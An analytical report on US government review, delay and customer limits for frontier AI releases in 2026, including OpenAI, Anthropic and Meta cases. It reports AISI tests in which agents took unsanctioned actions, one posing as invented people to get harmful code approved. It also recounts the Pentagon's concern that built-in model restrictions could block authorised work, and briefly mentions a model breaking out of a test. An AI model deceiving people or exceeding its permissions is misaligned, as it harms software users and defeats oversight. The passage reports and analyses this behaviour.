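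Nobody knows whether OpenAI needed the government's assent, because the company never tried to launch without it. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had let a 90-minute deadline pass and kept Fable online until it received a binding order. But Anthropic was being asked to withdraw a product that customers were already using, which is harder than holding back a new one. OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic.

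No official is known to have threatened OpenAI with a specific penalty, unless Techopedia's version of the Lutnick call is accurate. But the June directive made it easy to imagine one. Axios had already reported in May that developers were cooperating with Washington partly to avoid harsher measures.

The episode is weakest as evidence of how long the government could have delayed the release. OpenAI expected to wait a few weeks, and the government's request kept GPT-5.6 from the public for 13 days, nearly as long as the 18 days that Anthropic's customers lost Fable under a binding order. But OpenAI believed the launch was coming, so its wait doesn't show that it would have waited six months or given up on the model. Proving a de facto veto would require a case in which officials kept refusing and the developer kept waiting.

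The government could delay a release and control its scope, and it gained both powers without issuing an order. Critics used stronger terms. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was repurposing existing legal authorities into a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, argued that the country had had an "informal" one since Mythos, as Roytburg and Nolan report. Iwry's phrase fits the June directive better than the treatment of OpenAI, in which officials used no legal authority.

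The critics' complaint about missing rules applies whether or not the arrangement was a veto. The government published no criteria for approving customers, and a company that officials turned down had nowhere to appeal. That company would be in a weaker position than OpenAI, whose chief executive could at least argue with the commerce secretary, and it might never learn that OpenAI had proposed it. The lack of rules is also a problem for OpenAI's investors. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

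### The July reports and Gold Eagle

A week after GPT-5.6 came out, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun dictating which companies could have access to the latest frontier models. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to ChinaTechNews' republished version, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). One person said that future rollouts would need explicit government approval for the partners involved. That would leave little purpose for Glasswing and Daybreak as company-run programmes, and CNBC described their future as in doubt.

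A White House official gave CNBC much the same denial that Axios had received ten days earlier.

Several outlets repeated CNBC's story, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. Quartz (2026), for example, attributes the central claims to CNBC and adds no source of its own. It also describes Fable 5 as still restricted, nearly three weeks after Anthropic began restoring it.

One detail in CNBC's story is probably wrong, or at least garbled. A source said a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle would let the White House decide which companies could use new models. The administration had launched Gold Eagle on 14 July, but for a different purpose.

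AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can repair them. Several companies may scan the same program and report the same flaw, while the volunteers who maintain much open-source software lack the time or money to deal with the reports. Gold Eagle, the White House's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, is supposed to reduce this waste. Companies send in the flaws they find, and the clearinghouse checks that the flaws are real. According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), a team of industry and government engineers then decides which to repair first and works on the repairs. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run the clearinghouse jointly. The White House declined to name the companies taking part.

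In its announcement of Gold Eagle's launch, the White House (2026) does not mention approving a model's customers. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* describes participation as voluntary, finds no licensing requirement, and notes that the clearinghouse comes from section 2(d) of the June order. The review of frontier models, including the joint choice of trusted partners, comes from section 3, which Gold Eagle does not change.

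CNBC's source may have mixed up these two parts of the order, since officials were working on both in July. An earlier plan could have added to the confusion. In May, a CNN report in Egypt Independent described the proposed clearinghouse as a way to find and fix flaws in unreleased AI models, which would have put it much closer to decisions about releases. The clearinghouse the White House launched deals instead with flaws in the software that other organisations run.

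In practice, officials who choose Gold Eagle's participants could still end up influencing who gets new models early, because companies need access to a frontier model to use it to hunt for flaws. This is speculation, but it would explain why a person close to the process saw the clearinghouse as a gatekeeper.

The more important claim, that developers would need approval for their early partners, does not depend on Gold Eagle and goes further than the joint choice in the June order. Later events partly fit this claim. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that in August the public and much of the industry still did not know who was on the list of trusted partners. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it gave the model only to US organisations and said it was coordinating with the government to add others at home and abroad, according to Enikos'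 *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report of a Politico story. A company might coordinate because it has to or because it has promised to, and since June Anthropic had been under commitments to the Commerce Department that other developers did not share.

### When a short list can hold back a release

Most developers need far more than 20 customers to earn back what they spent on a model, so selling to only 20 approved customers is barely a release for them, even though the model is technically on the market.

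OpenAI charges for GPT-5.6 by the token, a unit of text a few characters long. Sol costs $5 per million tokens that a customer sends and $30 per million that the model produces, so revenue depends on heavy use. By launch day the developer has already paid to train the model and has only a short time to profit before a successor arrives. A 13-day hold equals about 15% of the 84 days that Fable 5 spent as Anthropic's newest general release. The share of sales lost would probably be smaller than that because some customers would wait and buy later, but others might sign up with a rival.

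OpenAI faced competition from several rivals. Anthropic began restoring Fable on 1 July, in the middle of the preview, and Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models the week GPT-5.6 came out. OpenAI and Anthropic had also filed confidentially for public share offerings at valuations approaching $1 trillion, according to Geo News. TheStreet (2026) argues that both had built their strategies around a fast, borderless rollout, while Washington was imposing a slower, supervised one. A company about to sell shares wants to tell investors when it can sell its next product, so officials have leverage over it if they can make that date uncertain, even without making threats.

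Control of the list can affect more businesses when a developer sells through cloud companies. Many businesses use a model through a cloud provider and have no direct contract with its developer, so keeping the provider off the list also shuts out every business that relies on it. Withholding approval from a few large providers can therefore have much the same effect as rejecting thousands of businesses one by one. If officials approve a provider but not its customers, the provider has to check each customer itself, and it may offer the model to nobody until the rules are clearer.

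A list of approved customers can also take the place of an export ban. AFP described the partners in OpenAI's preview as US-based, and OpenAI announced global preview access only on 7 July, the day of the reported green light. If AFP was right, foreign companies had to wait 11 days although no export control covered GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department did use export controls for Mythos 5, but when the model partly returned on 26 June, it too was available only to a list of US organisations, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. The request to OpenAI and the order to Anthropic had nearly the same effect on foreign customers.

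The strength of this pressure depends on how long access stays limited to the listed customers. If everyone knows that a general release will follow in two weeks, officials are only deciding who gets a head start. If the developer has no release date and most of its revenue would come from customers outside the list, it may accept almost any condition to reach them. The model could also become obsolete during a long preview, before the public gets it, and control over the first customers would then amount to a veto on the general release.

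### When the list gives officials little control

The same power is weak against a developer that does not want many customers. Anthropic never planned a general release of Mythos Preview, so when the White House objected to giving 70 more organisations access, the objection limited a defensive programme but did not threaten the company's main business. A developer may also want few customers because it is short of computing power. OpenAI planned to offer a very fast version of Sol in July on hardware from the chip company Cerebras, but only to selected customers until capacity grew. If officials had asked for a short list of customers for that version, OpenAI already intended to have one.

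Officials also cannot use a customer list to stop a developer from using its own model. OpenAI or Anthropic can use a new model for its own software and research before any outside customer gets it. The more valuable this internal use becomes, the easier it is for a developer to wait, although it still eventually needs customers to pay for the computing power.

A list of approved customers also limits access only as far as it is enforced. The forum users who got into Mythos were not on any list. Approved companies can also pass on a model's capabilities, for instance by building it into a product that thousands of other businesses use. Officials could demand limits on such resale, but they would then have to supervise the customers' customers, a much bigger job than reviewing 20 names. Open-weight models are even harder to control, because anyone can download the weights once they are published.

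Competition from abroad gives officials more leverage over American developers in the short run, but it also makes the restriction less useful. On 17 July, the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 and beat them on at least one independent benchmark. An American developer with such a rival loses more from each week of delay, but customers who can't get the American model can turn to a Chinese one. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) had warned in June that foreign governments and companies might decide not to build their future on American AI. Sacks reacted to Kimi K3 by writing that the rest of the world would not play by America's rules "if we bog ourselves down". Officials who want American models to dominate the world market therefore have their own reason to keep a preview short.

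## What happened to releases after the August 2026 framework?

Anthropic and OpenAI each released their most capable model yet within five weeks of 1 August, the date by which the White House said it had finished the August framework. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. They share an underlying model with the strongest cyber abilities of any the company had released, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level above GPT-5.6's rating. Both companies released these models even though they were the obvious ones to block if officials meant to stop models for their hacking skills.

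Neither the developer nor the government has to announce a review or publish its result, so the public record depends on what executives mention and what insiders leak. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Sam Altman confirmed that the government had reviewed Astra. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched more models on 22 September, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a report that US officials wanted to test new models before foreign partners did. Anthropic released its next pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, explains who can apply for the model but does not mention a government review.

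| Release | US government review | Known delay | Limit on customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Reported for Mythos 5.1, not confirmed by Anthropic | None | Fable: none. Mythos: vetted US organisations | ITPro, Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Confirmed by Altman | OpenAI slowed the release for safety testing | A few organisations first, paying users days later | Axios |
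| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Unknown | None | None | ITPro |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 22 September | Unknown | None | None | ITPro |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Unknown | None | Mythos: vetted organisations | Anthropic |

"None" in the table means only that nobody is known to have reported a delay or limit.

The record has large gaps. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in mid-November, and Google's Gemini 4 already appears in Anthropic's published benchmark results for Mythos 5.2. It is unclear whether officials reviewed these models or the latest ones from Meta and xAI. Reviews of Google's and xAI's models would not be surprising, since Google DeepMind and xAI have testing agreements with CAISI. But a record that covers only two companies cannot show whether the government treats all developers alike.

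### The Astra review

Altman called the review a "productive process", almost the same words he had used about the GPT-5.6 talks. He told Axios that it was voluntary but that "we of course did it." He does not seem to have seen declining as a serious option, though it is unclear from the remark whether he was being cautious or thought the review worthwhile. He also said that working closely with safety institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere would become more important as models improve.

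OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had not asked for any changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). In July, Altman had said that OpenAI made many changes to GPT-5.6 during its talks with officials. The Next Web considers Brockman's reassurance weaker than it sounds, because the government had no approval to give and so could not have withheld one. That is legally correct, but the government would still have had a veto in practice if OpenAI was unwilling to launch over an objection. Astra's release doesn't show whether it was, because officials apparently didn't object.

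Altman said the release took longer than he had hoped. The most likely reason is that OpenAI slowed it to add safety testing after realising that Astra might reach the Critical level, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes some of this work. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, the company tightened its internal controls and paused any Astra work that did not comply. It also required the model to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions, before staff could use it widely. If the government's review took place during the same weeks, it may not have added any delay.

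The dates suggest that officials did not get a full 30 days under the finished procedure. A 30-day review of Astra would have had to start on 4 August to finish by 3 September, and 4 August was the day officials took companies through the final text. A 30-day review of Mythos 5.1 would have had to start two days earlier. Either the reviews were shorter than the 30-day maximum, or they began under an earlier arrangement.

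OpenAI gave Astra first to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days". This gave businesses a chance to fix vulnerabilities before the wider release, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI presents the phases as its own plan. In July, however, a source told CNBC that early partners would need government approval. If that was right, officials also had a say in who got Astra first, but neither OpenAI nor the government has confirmed this.

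Even after a general release, a model's most sensitive abilities can remain restricted to approved users. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its ordinary safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code showing that an attacker could use a flaw. With the Daybreak Blue permissions, which are meant for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. Whoever decides which organisations get those permissions therefore controls access to much of what worried officials about the model, and can keep that control long after the public launch. For now OpenAI does the vetting. Its leadership also decided, on the recommendation of an internal safety group, that the safeguards were good enough to launch.

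### Mythos 5.1 and the US-only limit

Anthropic let anyone use Fable 5.1 but restricted direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations in the United States. The two models differ greatly in security work. Fable 5.1 still usually passes flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concludes that it helps no more with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote full working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts against Firefox's JavaScript engine, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. The test left out some of the browser's other defences.

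A bank in Frankfurt could therefore use the new model for ordinary programming but not for the hardest security work. It may still have benefited indirectly through Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs. Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to all customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan.

Two facts suggest that the government was involved in setting the limit. First, tbreak, a technology site in the United Arab Emirates, reports that Anthropic was coordinating any wider access with US officials, which it would have had less need to do if it had set the limit purely for its own reasons. Second, FedScoop reports that eight days after the launch, Anthropic's head of public-sector business, Teresa Carlson, told a conference that the company wanted the US government and the "five eye community" to have all its tools. That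 community is an intelligence partnership that includes the UK, so Anthropic apparently wanted to supply at least some of the foreigners it was leaving out.

But this limit predates the August framework. When the Commerce Department partly restored Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic could offer it only to approved US organisations, and the company may simply have kept that practice for the next model. It had also promised the department that it would cooperate on future models. Nobody has reported an export control on Mythos 5.1, so access appears to have been restricted without an order, although Anthropic had recently been under one.

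The limit seems to have eased within ten weeks. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 as available to vetted organisations through its verification programmes and does not restrict those organisations to the United States. It had also opened applications for Mythos 5.1's advanced cyber abilities to security teams more generally.

Anthropic's own releases made the limit less useful even sooner. Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long, multi-step cyberattacks. Opus 5.5, which the company launched three weeks later, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Customers got Opus 5.5 with safeguards on, so they could not freely use its cyberattack abilities, but a model with at least comparable underlying ability was on the market while foreign organisations were waiting for Mythos 5.1.

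### The request to keep models from British testers

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AISI until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that officials wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also helped make the GPT-5.6 request. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

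The stated reason is plausible for an unreleased model. AISI often works with safeguards switched off, and every extra organisation with such access is another place from which a dangerous capability could leak. The reason is less convincing for a model already on sale, as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol were by the time of the report. If the request covered them, AISI could still use the public versions, but the safeguards would keep it from seeing what the models can do without them. It would also have missed the period before launch, when a developer can most easily act on what testers find.

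A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI nonetheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, as its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee. Both statements can be true if the Americans tested Astra before the British did. Altman confirmed that the US government reviewed Astra, but nobody has published the order of the tests. The official may also have been presenting a new policy as an old one.

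Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Mint reports that the company appears to have followed the request, and Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's story. De Zoete gave a broader explanation, writing that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. The request may not have been the reason, because Anthropic was already withholding the model at its launch on 1 September and Politico did not say when the White House made the request.

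The US-only limit cannot be the whole explanation. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, yet let AISI test it. The White House's request could explain the change, but so could AISI's July tests, in which 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions recorded involved Mythos 5. In one run, an agent posed as several invented people to try to get a maintainer to approve harmful code for real open-source software. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic said that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had both contributed, and it paused some external cyber evaluations. It may therefore have had its own reasons for not giving AISI the next model.

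If the request made the difference, Anthropic risked more by refusing it than OpenAI did. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose export controls if Anthropic broke its promises, and OpenAI had made no comparable promises. The outcomes fit this explanation, since AISI got OpenAI's Astra but not Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. But with only one model from each company, they also fit several other explanations.

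The Greek news site enikos.gr, relaying Politico, describes the companies as choosing between withholding their models from AISI and risking the White House's displeasure. Giving in did them little harm, because AISI is a tester rather than a major customer, and they can launch a model without it. Even if both companies complied fully, that would show only that they defer to the White House when they have little to lose, not that they would shelve a model that was very expensive to train.

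The harm to Britain was greater. Anthropic had said in September 2025 that government testers saw its systems at several stages of development and that it used their findings to improve its safeguards. British officials played down the report and said AISI was still working closely with both companies. But a third party can apparently interrupt AISI's access even if AISI's agreements with the companies don't change.

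### Open-weight models as a comparison

The August framework reportedly covers only closed models, so open-weight releases might show how models fare without it. Amazon released the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December, which ruled out both a limited preview and a later recall. The choice is surprising because Amazon's warning about Fable had led the government to take that model off the market in June.

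However, a single open-weight release is a poor control for Astra or Mythos. The framework reportedly applies only to state-of-the-art models, so a less capable model might escape review even if it were closed. A fair comparison would need an American open-weight model about as capable as the best closed ones. If a company prepared to release one, officials might well try to intervene first, whether or not the framework covered it.

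OpenAI's models allow a closer comparison. The company rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Sol, "High" for cybersecurity and gave them the same safeguards. In June, officials had access to GPT-5.6 Sol limited to about 20 companies for 13 days. GPT-6 Sol launched in September with no reported limit. But OpenAI had already released the more powerful Astra by then, so GPT-6 Sol was no longer at the frontier.

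This suggests that officials restrict whichever models are most capable at the time, rather than all models above a fixed level of danger, which would fit the framework's reported focus on state-of-the-art models. A restriction would then tend to lose its purpose as soon as a better model came out. Alternatively, officials may have learned from GPT-5.6 that similar models were safe enough to release, or the new procedure may have let them raise concerns earlier and more quietly.

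### Counting refusals, delays and restrictions

The table covers eight named models, counting each Fable and Mythos separately. The public record for them is short:

- Refusals: none known.
- Delays: one, for Astra, which OpenAI attributes to its own safety testing. No developer has publicly blamed a delay on the government.
- Limits on customers: three, for Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and Astra's first days. Only the limit on Mythos 5.1 has a documented link to the government.
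- Limits on testers: one reported request, addressed to two companies.

A list of released models cannot include one that officials stopped, so the absence of refusals is close to guaranteed. A stopped model would be noticed only through a leak or an unexplained gap in a company's release schedule. Gaps are hard to interpret, since developers always have unreleased models. Altman told Axios that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". A company may hold a model back because it is unfinished, too expensive to run or, in the company's own view, unsafe.

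Delays are easy to miss for a similar reason. Outsiders can detect one only if the developer has announced a release date or someone reveals the original plan. If a company expects a 30-day review and includes it in its schedule, the launch will look on time even if the model could have come out a month earlier. Changes to a model are even harder to detect. Brockman had an incentive to mention that officials had asked for none, but a company that dropped a feature at their request might prefer not to say so. OpenAI has still not explained what it changed in GPT-5.6.

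The number of reviews is also secret. The public doesn't know which models the government considers covered, so outsiders can't work out what share of them had problems. The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report harm that a model causes before its release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. If reviewers found that a model had broken out of a test, the public might learn of it only if the developer disclosed it.

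Leaks have the opposite effect, because conflict makes a better story than a routine review. Reporters learned of the limits on GPT-5.6 before the preview opened, and unnamed sources also told them about the request concerning AISI. Blocking a flagship model from OpenAI or Anthropic would affect hundreds of employees, as well as investors and partners who had planned around its release. That would be hard to keep quiet for four months, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that it has not happened. It is much weaker evidence about smaller developers, which fewer reporters follow, or about a feature that a company removed after a private conversation.

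## What could a developer lose by refusing a request?

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 when officials asked it to, although nobody has confirmed that they threatened the company with anything. Whether it could have said no depends on what it expected to happen next. Critics who see a de facto veto rely heavily on that expectation, and Adam Conner's article for the Center for American Progress makes the argument most fully. It has four steps:

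1. The government has shown, through the June directive, that it will take a model off the market.
2. Other developers saw it happen.
3. Every later request therefore carries an "implicit threat" of the same treatment, even if no official mentions it.
4. A developer that agrees under such a threat has not agreed freely, so the review is voluntary "in name only".

Conner also points to an earlier warning to OpenAI, which had seen a rival suffer for holding out. By his account, OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified systems one day after the government acted against Anthropic for trying to negotiate the terms of similar work. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still called the review arrangement a de facto licensing system.

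### Do the four steps hold?

The first step is true but covers too narrow a case to support the argument. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable 5 with the government, so it had not declined a review. At most, it had declined to withdraw a model that customers were already using. The directive is therefore evidence of what can happen to a developer that keeps a model online over officials' objections, but much weaker evidence of what can happen to one that never submits its model.

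The second step is not in serious doubt, but developers may have drawn different lessons from what they saw, which included the government lifting the controls after 18 days. Conner says OpenAI certainly took note, and it surely did, but OpenAI had been discussing its launch with officials since before Anthropic's models went offline.

The White House's denial that anyone needs permission does little to rebut the third step, because officials can threaten a company without requiring it to hold a permit. They could have weakened the threat by promising not to use export controls against a developer that declines a review, but no such promise is public. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the export-control chief, gave Congress a warning about his bureau's "tools" that suggests officials might use those controls. His warning is the best evidence for the third step, but it came too late to explain why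 OpenAI complied in June.

The fourth step is the weakest because it requires showing that the threat caused the consent. On the day of the preview, Altman posted "Bad news" and wrote that the limited launch had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", as Conner quotes him. This is strong evidence that OpenAI would have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June if officials had not intervened, but it doesn't show why OpenAI gave way. Besides calling the preview the best route to a wider release, the company said it wanted to help the administration design "a repeatable process for future model releases", according to Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. OpenAI could have written that out of fear or a wish to cooperate.

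Developers also withhold models for their own reasons. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's safety requirements, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. Nobody has reported that the government asked OpenAI to withhold the model.

No developer is known to have suffered for declining a review, but this is weak evidence against Conner, because if the threat worked perfectly, nobody would refuse and officials would have nobody to punish. It is more useful to look at what officials could do to a developer and at the few cases in which one resisted.

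### What officials could take away

The most obvious penalty is another export-control letter. Anthropic is the most exposed because it made promises to get its models back. Other developers have made no such promises, but they have seen how quickly a letter takes effect.

The government can also stop buying from a developer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract is small for a company valued at close to $1 trillion, and losing it would hardly make a developer shelve a flagship model. But the Pentagon went much further than ending a contract when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

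A developer could also lose the government's goodwill, which is harder to measure. The August framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", according to a source familiar with the talks cited in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. OpenAI and Anthropic had particular reasons to want this goodwill in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how, with share offerings ahead, they had to convince investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were safe. A public fight with the White House would have made both harder.

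After the two companies disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other firms' systems, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and a House committee asked Altman for a briefing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). Altman had visited the White House the week before to discuss the voluntary tests and OpenAI's coming products. A company under that scrutiny could benefit from goodwill in Washington, though nobody has shown that officials offered help in return for compliance.

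### The supply-chain-risk designation

In March 2026, during the dispute over military use of Claude, the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. This let the government bar contractors, subcontractors and other vendors from using Anthropic's products, so the penalty also affected customers who had no part in the dispute.

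Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts split. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of them. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic had said that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block work the military considered authorised. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble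 intentions" but held that the statute applies to a supplier's actions regardless of its motives. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Anthropic has challenged that ruling too. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defence work, but the ruling does not exclude the company from the rest of the government. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to trace indirect uses of Anthropic's technology and to expect demands that they certify compliance. A defence firm might, for example, have bought a coding tool that runs on Claude. Some firms may find it simpler to drop Claude altogether,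 and Anthropic would then lose business that the order did not cover.

The designation punished Anthropic over contract terms, not a model release, so it supports Conner only indirectly. It should still worry a developer considering a refusal. One court has found that officials used a purchasing power to retaliate against a critic. The other court's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, since every developer of closed models trains and updates them and builds in refusals. According to the National Law Review article, the government could also use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

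The statute fits a refusal of pre-release review less well than it fits the Pentagon's case, which depended on what Claude might fail to do inside the Pentagon's own systems. Declining a review creates no such problem, so officials would have to argue that an untested model is itself a risk to the systems that use it. That argument isn't absurd, but it would more easily justify not buying the model than keeping it from the public.

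### Reasons to refuse anyway

A developer that waits may lose customers to a rival that does not. Refusing can also send customers to rivals if the model is later shut down, and by then they will have built it into their work. Competition therefore makes a long wait hard to accept, but it does not make a short wait much worse than refusing and risking a shutdown.

Unlike other competitors, Chinese developers do not need the White House's goodwill. Restrictions on American releases could give them an advantage in developing and selling models abroad, according to RANE, a risk-analysis firm. The August framework also reportedly does not cover open-weight models, and many of the best of these are Chinese, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios. Officials have considered other ways to restrict Chinese models, such as trade blacklisting or making American companies that host them liable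 for breaches.

Public objection gives a developer some protection. Security experts wrote an open letter against the export controls, and Combs counts at least 100 signatories to what is probably that letter. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, called the restrictions a "power grab". The government lifted its controls on Anthropic soon afterwards, but by then Anthropic had fixed the flaw and made promises, so it is hard to say how much the protest mattered.

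The government also needs the models, and federal agencies were among the first to get Mythos 5 back in June. But the Pentagon was removing Claude in the same months, so at least one very large customer would rather go without a model than accept its developer's terms. A developer is safest when officials depend on a model that nobody else can match, an advantage Anthropic had with Mythos for a few weeks at most.

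### When does waiting pay?

A simple calculation shows how these pressures combine. It is an illustration and not an estimate of any company's position.

Suppose officials ask a developer to hold back a finished model. If it agrees, it loses 13 days of the model's revenue, the length of the GPT-5.6 preview. If it launches anyway, it risks an 18-day shutdown like Fable's. Its older models keep selling in both cases. Let *p* be the chance that defiance leads to a shutdown. Defiance then costs 18*p* days of revenue on average, and waiting is cheaper only if

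18*p* > 13, or *p* > 13/18 ≈ 72%.

A developer that cared only about the shutdown should therefore launch unless it thought a shutdown quite likely.

Now suppose that a shutdown of the same length also causes other losses worth 50 days of revenue, for example from cancelled contracts, nervous customers and a delayed share offering. The average cost of refusing rises to 68*p*, and the threshold falls to 13/68, or about 19%. The developer should now wait whenever *p* is above that, even if it thinks the government will probably do nothing.

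The result also depends on how long officials want the developer to wait. The last column of the table uses a wait of 84 days, which is how long Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest general release.

| Other losses, in days of revenue | Waiting 13 days pays if the chance of a shutdown exceeds | Waiting 84 days pays if the chance of a shutdown exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | Never pays |
| 50 | 19% | Never pays |
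| 200 | 6% | 39% |

If a developer's other losses amount to 50 days, it would accept a two-week wait to avoid a fairly small risk of a shutdown, but it would not give up 84 days even to avoid a certain one. The same threat can therefore let the government delay a release without letting it veto one. For a veto, the other losses must be very large, or officials must be able to repeat the shutdown for as long as the developer resists.

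The Pentagon contract alone would equal 50 days of revenue only for a model that earned $4 million a day, and a flagship model from OpenAI or Anthropic presumably earns much more. For the total loss to reach 50 days of revenue, most of it would have to come from elsewhere, such as contractors dropping the product or investors losing confidence. Nobody outside the companies can estimate either of those losses well.

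The calculation leaves out several things. A developer does not know in advance that the wait will last 13 days, and if it fears a month, refusing looks better. A company about to sell shares may fear one large loss more than the average suggests, which favours waiting. Officials could also cancel contracts without shutting anything down. The chance of a shutdown is the hardest number to estimate, because one order after one refused ultimatum is far too little evidence.

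### Meta stayed out

In June 2026 Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to share its models with the government for testing. The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* cites a New York Times report that the administration was emailing Meta to press it to join. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed seven weeks earlier. Meta told reporters that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon. Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* notes that the other companies had reportedly been sharing models for months.

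Meta kept releasing models. On 9 July, about two weeks after the report, it launched Muse Spark 1.1 and opened it to outside developers. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) cites only the company's own safety framework in explaining the decision to release the model. Although Meta could not rule out that the model posed a "high" cybersecurity risk without safeguards, nobody has reported that officials tried to stop the release.

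The administration did not exclude Meta afterwards either. It invited the company to the August meeting on the framework. CNA reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the White House's AI accord on 29 September alongside the heads of companies that had joined the testing programme much earlier, and that Meta was at the follow-up meeting in December. It is unclear whether Meta ever signed a testing agreement.

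This counts against Conner's claim that developers have no real choice about taking part. Meta put off joining for weeks while officials pressed it, and the only known consequence was that it received more email. But the case is a mild test, because Meta was promising to join, which gave officials a reason to be patient. Its model, Muse Spark 1.1, was also well behind its rivals at hacking, so officials who worried about another Mythos had little reason to fight over it. On CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-step cyberattacks, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 0.5%, against 26% for GPT-5.5 and 16.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

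Meta's plans for open models also suited the administration. In August Zuckerberg published an essay urging Washington to support American open models against Chinese ones, and Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). In October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it called the most powerful US open model, as The News International's *Meta releases Muse Spark for Mac-optimized AI* reports. The administration might be less patient with a developer of closed models.

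### The NSA asks for a pause

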